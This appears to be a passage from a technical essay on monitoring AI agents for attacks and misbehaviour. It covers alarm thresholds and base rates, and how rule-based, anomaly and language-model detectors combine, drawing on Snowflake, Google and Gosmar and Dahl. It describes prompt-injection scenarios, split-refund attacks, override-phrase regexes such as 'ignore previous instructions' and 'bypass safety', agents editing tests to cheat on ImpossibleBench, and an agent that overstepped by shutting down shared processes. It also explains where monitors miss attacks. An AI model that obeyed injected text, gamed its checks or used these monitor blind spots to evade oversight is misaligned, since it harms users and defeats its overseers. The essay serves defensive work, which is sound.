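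A team without recorded attacks can still set a threshold using only harmless sessions. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) do this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, with a detector for agents that quietly fail at their tasks. They set the threshold to flag about 10% of good runs, as Min and colleagues did with their activation detector. If 1% of runs fail, at most about 9% of the detector's alarms can be correct, even if it catches every failure. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs to review first.

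This suggests choosing the threshold by the number of alarms the team can handle. If analysts in the bell-curve example have time for 30 sessions a day, they can read the 30 with the highest scores, which would include about 1.3 of the day's 1.8 attacks. But with a fixed number of alarms, the workload stays constant even when the detector stops working. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on unfamiliar tools, they tried resetting the thresholds to restore the usual number of alarms. One detector's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%, and a team that watched only the number of alarms wouldn't have noticed.

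### Unusual work and attacks

The calculation so far takes the false positive rate as given. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave reasons to expect a high rate from anomaly detectors. They asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find attacks on their networks after years of promising research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities are common. And an anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, whereas the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this difference the *semantic gap*.

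The point about variety seems to carry over to agents. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) retested a detector for attacks on agents' stored memories on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The detector flagged 41.2% of them. It raised an alarm whenever the agent looked something up in its memory, even once, before sending a message. Some models do this habitually and others don't, so the false positive rate depended on the model. The experiment made the lookup mandatory in half the sessions, so 41.2% isn't an estimate for everyday work. But a support agent would set off this detector every time it checked its notes on a customer before replying.

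The detector's original test did not reveal the problem because it included no ordinary work. In all of its "harmless" sessions, an attacker had poisoned the memory but a defence had stopped the theft.

The semantic gap could be narrower for agents than for networks, because an agent's trace usually begins with a written request, while a network packet seldom shows what anyone wanted. A language model can compare the agent's actions with that request, as AlignmentCheck does, but it may still misjudge them.

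Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, is the source of the 66.7% false positive rate that Zavrak cites for a supervised detector. Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, mostly about attacks, and had it classify 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
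|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The 66.7% is 10 out of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, the model flagged everything. Its precision was 47.4% on a set that was half malicious, which is slightly worse than choosing traces at random.

The model wrongly flagged an agent for data theft after it queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. It also classified a disk-space check as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources. Del Rosario then told the model that most company workflows are harmless and gave a very similar database report as an example, but the results didn't change at all. Del Rosario blames the training data, which by the paper's estimate was about 90% attack material, and suggests retraining with equal numbers of harmless and malicious workflows.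 That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on this model.

The model had also scored 74% on a multiple-choice quiz about security, so knowing what data theft is doesn't seem to help much in deciding whether a particular emailed report is an example of it.

### Snowflake's two trials

In October 2026, Snowflake, a cloud data company, published two accounts of a detector it runs on its own employees' agents, which are among the few reports about real work rather than benchmarks. The detector uses language models to read each *trajectory*, Snowflake's term for the ordered objectives, decisions and actions in a trace. It looks for users who direct an agent to do harm and for agents that exceed their task. The results therefore show how hard it is to judge agent activity, but they don't measure how well a statistical baseline would perform.

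In one account, reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Precision was 3.4% counting only the confirmed cases, and would be 8.0% if every unresolved case turned out to be real. Most of the false alarms came from work that looks risky, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. It doesn't present these figures as the accuracy to expect in normal operation, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The confirmed cases also include attempts that other controls had already blocked.

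Snowflake's other account describes a two-stage version, in which a small, cheap model screens every trajectory and a stronger model examines the ones it flags, using further information about the user and the task. In a trial with about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was real, since an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by people writing software in a way that resembled scanning a network.

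One confirmed incident in 12,000 trajectories suggests that a base rate of one in 10,000 is the right order of magnitude for this kind of work. But a single case is weak evidence, and the count excludes any incidents the system and its checks missed.

Snowflake now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. If one in 10,000 trajectories is malicious and the system catches every malicious one, at least 5% of the flagged trajectories are malicious. The share could be much higher, because "less than 0.2%" could mean 35 flags a day or only five.

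### Authorisation as evidence

The stronger model also uses information such as the user's role and permissions. The value of this information is clearest in a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from people whose job is to attack Snowflake's systems to find weaknesses. The system initially found potentially risky activity by every one of these people, but it issued no alerts once it took account of the scope of their authorised testing.

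This information can settle cases that a trace alone can't, because a break-in and an authorised test of the same server may consist of the same commands. Similarly, a note from the billing manager approving 300 apologies would explain why the support agent read 300 records the morning after a billing failure, which further statistics on record counts could not do.

Precision was 3.4% without authorisation data and one in three with it, but the difference can't be attributed to that data. The 3.4% refers to sessions and the one in three to users, the staff were different, and three flagged users are too few for a percentage.

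Authorisation can also hide an attack. If the label "security tester" is enough to suppress an alarm, it is hard to catch a tester who goes beyond the agreed systems or an attacker who takes over a tester's agent. The absence of alerts in 6,000 sessions could mean that the system judged every session correctly, or that it had effectively stopped checking these users. Limiting authorisation to named systems, actions and dates reduces this risk, since anything outside those limits still counts as evidence. Someone should also stage a few out-of-scope actions to check that they set off an alarm.

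### Why few alarms don't prove few misses

When attacks are rare, alarms are unreliable, but a session without one is very likely to be harmless even if the detector is poor. In the example with 18,000 sessions, that likelihood is 99.999%, and it would still be 99.99% with a detector that never raised an alarm. Axelsson noted that this probability stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate, so it can't be used to judge whether a detector works.

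Overall accuracy can also mislead when attacks are rare. Snowflake mentions an accuracy of 98.2% for some fast decision models. If one session in 10,000 were malicious, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

The same caution applies to Salesforce's figure of fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts. OpenAI has published somewhat stronger evidence about its internal monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had checked tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own staged tests, and none at the highest level. It also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately.

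That last result does test for misses, but the test is probably easy, because employees report only behaviour they notice. Both the employee and the monitor may miss a note that an agent quietly adds to its own memory. The number of reports also matters, because even if the monitor had flagged all of ten reported interactions, it could still be missing a quarter of such cases.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is an impractical way to find missed attacks when attacks are rare. With the detector in the example, an analyst would have to read about 100,000 sessions to find one. Snowflake's second account describes a method that needs less human reading. Three language models read every trace, including those the detector had passed, and people reviewed the traces on which the models disagreed. This should find some missed attacks, but not those that all three models miss. Snowflake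 doesn't say how many it found.

Staged attacks give a direct estimate of the detector's miss rate. If a team runs 20 and the detector catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 14% of attacks of that kind. The estimate doesn't extend to novel threats, because the team can stage only attacks it has thought of.

### How much analyst time do the alarms take?

Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to review an alarm. This is only an assumption: some false alarms take seconds to dismiss, and a real attack can take days to investigate. At 18,000 sessions a day, with one in 10,000 malicious, the workload would be roughly this:

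| Detector | Alarms a day | Hours of review a day | True alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 182 | 30 | 1.6 |
| 70% detection, 0.1% false positives | 19 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Snowflake's upper limit of 0.2% flagged | 36 | 6 | Unknown |
| Del Rosario's model | 12,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

Thirty hours of review a day, seven days a week, would take five or six people working full-time. They would spend about 19 hours reviewing about 112 alarms for each attack they found.

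Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack would do. If each review costs £10, the company pays about £1,120 for each attack it finds. That is cheap if the attack would have exposed thousands of customer records, but expensive if it would have issued one improper refund.

Axelsson argues that people can't work this way. No experiments had measured how security staff cope with false alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms even when they had time to investigate every one. Small systems have the same problem. With 400 sessions a day, the support agent's detector would raise only four false alarms a day, but its analyst would see a real attack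 only about once every four weeks.

Analysts also make mistakes. If they correctly dismiss 99% of the 180 false alarms, they still report 1.8 attacks a day that never happened, which is as many as the real ones. Serious consequences, such as suspending an employee, should require more evidence than one analyst's review. Snowflake's reviewers have to give a reason for every decision and can ask for more context. The company treats an alarm as grounds for investigation, not as a finding about a person.

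*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond to signals. They are meant as a middle course, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. The odds calculation shows why waiting for more evidence can help. In the example, one alarm gives a 0.9% chance of an attack. A second, independent alarm about the same agent would multiply the odds by 90 again and raise the chance to about 45%.

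However, false alarms about the same agent are rarely independent. An agent that always checks its memory before sending a message would set off the memory detector every time, so repeated alarms would add no evidence of an attack. Waiting for a second alarm also gives an attacker more time. If the support agent mails out 300 records in a single session, the second alarm would come too late to stop the theft.

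## How should the two layers be combined?

For most agents, a security team should let either layer raise an alarm but let only precise rules block an action automatically. An anomaly alarm is usually false, so it should lead to a review or a temporary limit on the agent. Requiring both layers to agree removes most false alarms, but it also misses every attack that no rule matches, and anomaly detection is meant to catch those attacks.

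### Either, both or a cascade

Suppose the rules detect 60% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the anomaly detector detects 50% with a rate of 1%. If an alarm from either layer counts, an attack escapes only when both layers miss it. If the layers make their mistakes independently, the combined detection rate is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$$

The same calculation for harmless sessions gives a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If both layers have to fire, the rates multiply, giving a detection rate of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and a false positive rate of 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.001%.

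With 18,000 sessions a day, of which one in 10,000 is malicious, the arrangements compare like this:

| Arrangement | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 60% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 18 | 5.7% |
| Anomaly detector alone | 50% | 1% | 0.9 | 180 | 0.5% |
| Either | 80% | 1.1% | 1.4 | 198 | 0.7% |
| Both | 30% | 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% |

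Adding the anomaly detector to the rules finds about one extra attack every three days, and analysts have to review about 500 extra false alarms for each one.

A *cascade* runs a lightweight layer on every session and a slower or more compute-intensive layer only on the sessions the first selects. In its usual form it works like "both", because a session sets off an alarm only if the first stage selects it and the second confirms it. The second stage can't recover attacks that the first one drops, so if the first selects half of the attacks, the cascade finds at most half, even with a perfect second stage.

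The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the bell-curve detector in the earlier threshold example would forward 70% of attacks and 18 harmless sessions a day. At 5%, it would forward 98% of attacks, but the second stage would also have to read 900 harmless sessions a day. A team can also send certain sessions, such as those that issue refunds, and a small random sample straight to the second stage. Snowflake's two-stage detector instead uses a small language model as its first stage, so it can select sessions based on their content.

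### Shared blind spots

Two detectors seldom make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of all attacks are conspicuous, such as bulk thefts, and half are quiet, like the impostor's request for a home address. The rules detect 90% of the conspicuous attacks and 30% of the quiet ones, while the anomaly detector detects 90% and 10%, so their averages are still 60% and 50%. If their misses are independent within each kind of attack, alerting when either one fires detects 99% of the conspicuous attacks and 37% of the quiet ones. That averages 68%, compared with 80% if their misses were independent across all attacks.

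Shared false alarms harm "both" even more. A security review or a billing failure can trigger a rule and also look unusual. In the worst case, every harmless session that triggers a rule also triggers the anomaly detector. The false positive rate for "both" is then 0.1%, a hundred times what it would be if the two layers' false alarms were independent, and precision falls from 75% to about 3%.

The averages also don't show how well each combination detects novel threats. When an attack matches no rule, "both" never detects it, and "either" detects it exactly as often as the anomaly detector does alone.

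### Sentinel Agents

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured several combinations on the same messages. Their "sentinel" reads the messages that three agents exchange while planning a trip. It reports suspicious ones to a coordinator, which can quarantine the sender. The sentinel's rules are four regular expressions:

| Rule | What it matches |
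|---|---|
| Override | "Ignore", "forget" or "disregard", followed within 80 characters by "rule", "instruction" or "previous" |
| Developer mode | Phrases such as "developer mode" and "bypass safety" |
| Secret marker | Words such as "password", "token" and "credential" |
| File leak | Names of sensitive files, such as `.env` and `/etc/passwd` |

A behaviour check compares each message with the sender's earlier ones in the same conversation. It fires if the sender posts more than eight messages in ten seconds, repeats a four-word phrase from at least two earlier messages, or writes a message far longer than usual. Only the length test uses an average and standard deviation, so the check is closer to a set of rules about behaviour than to a learned baseline.

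The third detector is a language model, Gemma 4 12B, which scores each message for five kinds of attack. Gosmar and Dahl tested everything on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by another model.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 50 |
| Behaviour check | 28 | 0 |
| Language model | 419 | 57 |
| Rules or behaviour check | 158 | 50 |
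| Rules or language model | 419 | 84 |
| Any of the three | 419 | 84 |
| Both rules and language model | 130 | 23 |
| At least two of the three | 158 | 23 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 |

Gemma flagged all 130 attacks that the rules matched, so the rules added 27 false alarms and no new detections. The two detectors also had 23 false alarms in common, compared with about six expected if their mistakes had been independent.

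In Gosmar and Dahl's cascade, the developer-mode and file-leak rules can flag a message on their own, and the language model judges every other message. Unlike in the usual cascade, the first stage never clears a message. The cascade was as accurate as the model alone and avoided 89 of the 1,000 model calls. Each call took about 9.5 seconds on a laptop, while the rules took well under a millisecond. In real traffic the saving would probably be much smaller, because few messages would match either rule.

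The two rules were also less precise than the result with Gemma suggests. Qwen3 8B, a more cautious model, flagged 217 attacks and 11 harmless messages by itself. The cascade flagged 232 and 23, so at least 12 of the 89 messages the two rules matched were harmless. The test was hard because it deliberately included harmless messages with suspicious phrases. But Gosmar and Dahl chose the two rules by reading them, and a team should also run a rule on its own traffic before letting it act alone.

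Adding the rules and the behaviour check to Qwen3 raised its detection rate from 43% to 55%, but also raised its false positive rate from 2.2% to 11.6%. Lowering Qwen3's alarm thresholds worked better, raising detection from 40% to 69% and false positives from 1.6% to 4.1% on messages held back from the tuning. It makes sense to tune the first detector before adding another to catch what it misses.

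The main test provides little evidence about the behaviour check, because nearly every conversation was a single message. Gosmar and Dahl therefore ran the rules and the behaviour check on 100 longer conversations, half of them attacks. The rules detected 23 of the 50 attacks with no false alarms. The behaviour check detected 40 but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations. Together they detected all 50 attacks and flagged the same 25 harmless conversations.

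In this test, each method caught the attacks that the other missed. The rules missed every burst of messages and every case of repeated probing, while the behaviour check missed every attack that switched senders. However, the behaviour check also flagged every harmless conversation in which someone repeated a question. Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing its output to the language model or the coordinator as evidence, not as a decision. The combined detection rate was perfect, but the attacks were synthetic and of four planned types, so the two methods would probably miss some real attacks.

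### Google's layered system

Google runs a detector for known threats alongside one for anomalies, and the anomaly detector is a cascade. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, Agent Threat Detection looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to known bad addresses, while Agent Anomaly Detection looks for unusual behaviour. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for known threats, including one that fires when a command searches an agent's container for passwords or private keys.

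Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* explains its three layers with the example of an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, each time from a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit policy.

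A statistical first pass scans all sessions and flags this one because its calls are numerous and repetitive. A language model then reads the whole exchange and identifies it as systematic scraping. If a case needs closer study, a third layer examines individual calls and how their arguments changed over the conversation. Here the system reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends steps such as limiting how often this user can call the tool.

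The 95% is the finding's confidence score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. It isn't a measure of accuracy. Checking it would require reviewing many findings with that score to see whether about 95% were correct. Google's documentation reports no such check and gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the system. Even a true anomaly may be harmless, since the user might be preparing a stock list for an auditor.

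The example also suits a statistical first pass because scraping a catalogue takes many calls. But if the support agent reads one record for the wrong customer, the number of calls is normal and the first pass may drop the session. The language model might have detected that the record didn't match the ticket, but it receives only the sessions that the first pass selects. Google Cloud describes the first layer as a way to "down-sample baseline traffic" and balance coverage against cost, but doesn't specify what share of attacks that layer keeps.

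The system analyses logs outside the agent's live work, so it adds no delay but can't stop the calls it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls or halt a later turn in the conversation. This could interrupt a long scrape if the finding arrives in time, but it would not recover 300 customer records that the agent had already emailed.

### Block, limit or review

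The right response depends on how often the alarm is correct and what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the precision of the alarm, $H$ the harm that blocking prevents when the alarm is right, and $C$ the cost of blocking harmless work. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example with 18,000 sessions, the right-hand side is about 200 for an anomaly alarm, 17 for a rule alarm and 0.33 for an alarm from both layers, if the two layers are independent. If a wrongly blocked reply costs the company £5, blocking on an anomaly alarm is worthwhile only when the attack would cost more than about £1,000, compared with about £83 for a rule alarm. A theft of thousands of records could cost more than either amount, but blocking on anomaly alarms would still wrongly block 180 sessions a day.

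Limiting what an agent can do usually disrupts less work than blocking it. When the support agent reads 300 records in a morning, the company can hold the agent's outgoing email while someone checks why. If the agent was writing to customers about a billing failure, 300 apologies go out an hour late. The hold also keeps the agent from emailing the records outside the company if an instruction planted in a ticket caused the reads.

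For the support agent, the responses might look like this:

| Alarm | Response |
|---|---|
| A tested, precise rule matches, such as a command to delete every file | Block the call |
| A broad rule matches, such as an injection phrase in a ticket | Mark the text and send it for further checks |
| The session is unusual | Hold outgoing email or cap further reads, then review |
| A rule and the anomaly detector both fire | Suspend the session and alert an analyst at once |

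In the last row, either layer can raise an alarm, and alarms raised by both get higher priority. Analysts therefore respond faster when the layers agree, and they still see attacks that only one layer flags.

Some companies let a language model block tool calls, an approach between a fixed rule and an anomaly score. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a judge that compares each proposed call with the user's request and the company's plain-language rules. In Google's example, a finance agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. But a language model may give different verdicts on the same case, so Google recommends that companies first do a dry run, in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything.

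Developers can also set the response in advance, according to the harm an action could cause. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who recommend sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score. Low-impact actions with high confidence can run unattended. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar design. Gemini's agent combines fast rules with a model's review of the commands it runs, and it is designed to ask the user for explicit confirmation before high-impact actions.

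A team should be more careful about automating responses that depend on the type of attack. Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks in Gosmar and Dahl's test but put only eight of them in the right category. If the coordinator had revoked credentials for identity attacks and only quarantined senders for prompt injection, it would usually have chosen the wrong response to the identity attacks.

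### While the baseline is still forming

Teams have to rely mostly on rules while a new agent builds up a history. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection, compared with Salesforce's 14-day warm-up. Help Net Security points out that those agents are already at work while the data accumulates.

An anomaly detector can't flag anything without a baseline, which is another reason not to require both layers to agree before raising an alert. Under that requirement, rule matches would raise no alerts until the detector had a baseline. Gosmar and Dahl's behaviour check has a small version of this problem. Unless it detects a burst of messages, it gives no verdict until a sender has posted at least two earlier messages. If either layer can raise an alert alone, the rules work from the first message.

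Attack signatures won't cover novel threats during the warm-up, but limiting the agent's permissions can reduce the harm those threats do. One such limit is *default-deny*, which blocks every tool call the company hasn't explicitly allowed. The AWS and SANS specialists call it the most critical pattern in agent security. For its first month, the support agent could work under tighter limits, with a person approving every refund.

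Meanwhile, the anomaly detector can score every session without raising alarms. At 400 sessions a day, the team has about 12,000 scored sessions after 30 days to use in choosing a threshold. The detector can then start sending alarms to analysts, and later apply temporary limits if its false positive rate is low enough.

### Turning a confirmed anomaly into a rule

Once an analyst confirms that an anomaly was an attack, the team can use it as an example to write a rule for that threat. If the attack recurs, a check that takes little compute can then stop it before the tool call runs.

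*Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026) describes a Google scenario in which a support agent handles an order for a $29 docking station and a $120 software licence. A plain-language policy denies refunds of more than $30 on opened digital goods. An attacker splits the refund for the licence into eight requests of $20, and each one passes. The anomaly detector compares the total with the order's value of $149 and raises an alarm. An administrator then adds a policy, which takes effect without a change to the agent's code.

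The new rule can act much earlier than the anomaly detector. If the detector raises an alarm when the total passes $149, the agent has already paid out $140 and is on its eighth refund. A rule that applies the $30 limit to the total refunded on each item would stop the second refund.

The rule should describe what made the behaviour harmful. Suppose a planted ticket led the support agent to mail records to an outside address. A rule that matches that address would catch only a repeat of the same attack, while a rule that matches any address not on the ticket would catch many variations. The broader rule may also flag mail to a customer's lawyer, so the team has to test it on the agent's past work.

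If the rule raises no alarms on 12,000 harmless sessions, its false positive rate is probably below 0.025%, which for this agent means fewer than about three false alarms a month. Google is building a similar test into its system. According to Help Net Security, users will be able to write their own anomaly detectors in plain language, combine them with fixed rules and check the result on past traffic. After such a test, a team could have the rule only log its matches for a few weeks before letting it block anything.

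Plain-language descriptions of an anomaly sometimes also improve a language model judge. Zhong and colleagues tested this with clusters of cheating that Hodoscope had found on ImpossibleBench. In less than ten minutes, they picked six actions by hand, such as changes to a test's expected result. They added these to the judge's instructions, with comments on why they counted as cheating. The original instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to tests.

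| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Detection rate without | Detection rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 5%. The examples raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC by 6.5 percentage points, but its detection rate stayed at zero. GPT-4.1 improved on both measures. GPT-5.4-mini got much worse, perhaps because, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, the examples made it focus on a few patterns and rely less on its own broader judgement. Even with the examples, neither of the weaker judges performed nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano did without them, so switching to a better model would have helped far more than adding examples.

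The six examples came from the same benchmark as the test, which should have made them especially useful. Zhong and colleagues didn't try other examples, so a different six might have helped or harmed the judges more. A team that adds a newly confirmed attack to its judge's instructions should therefore rerun its old test cases to check whether the judge has become worse at detecting other attacks.

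A separate fixed rule avoids that risk because it leaves the judge's instructions alone. On ImpossibleBench, the rule could flag any edit to a test file, since the tasks have no honest solution and the judge's instructions forbid changing the tests. In an ordinary software project, agents often have good reasons to update tests, so the rule would produce many false alarms and should only send the change for review.
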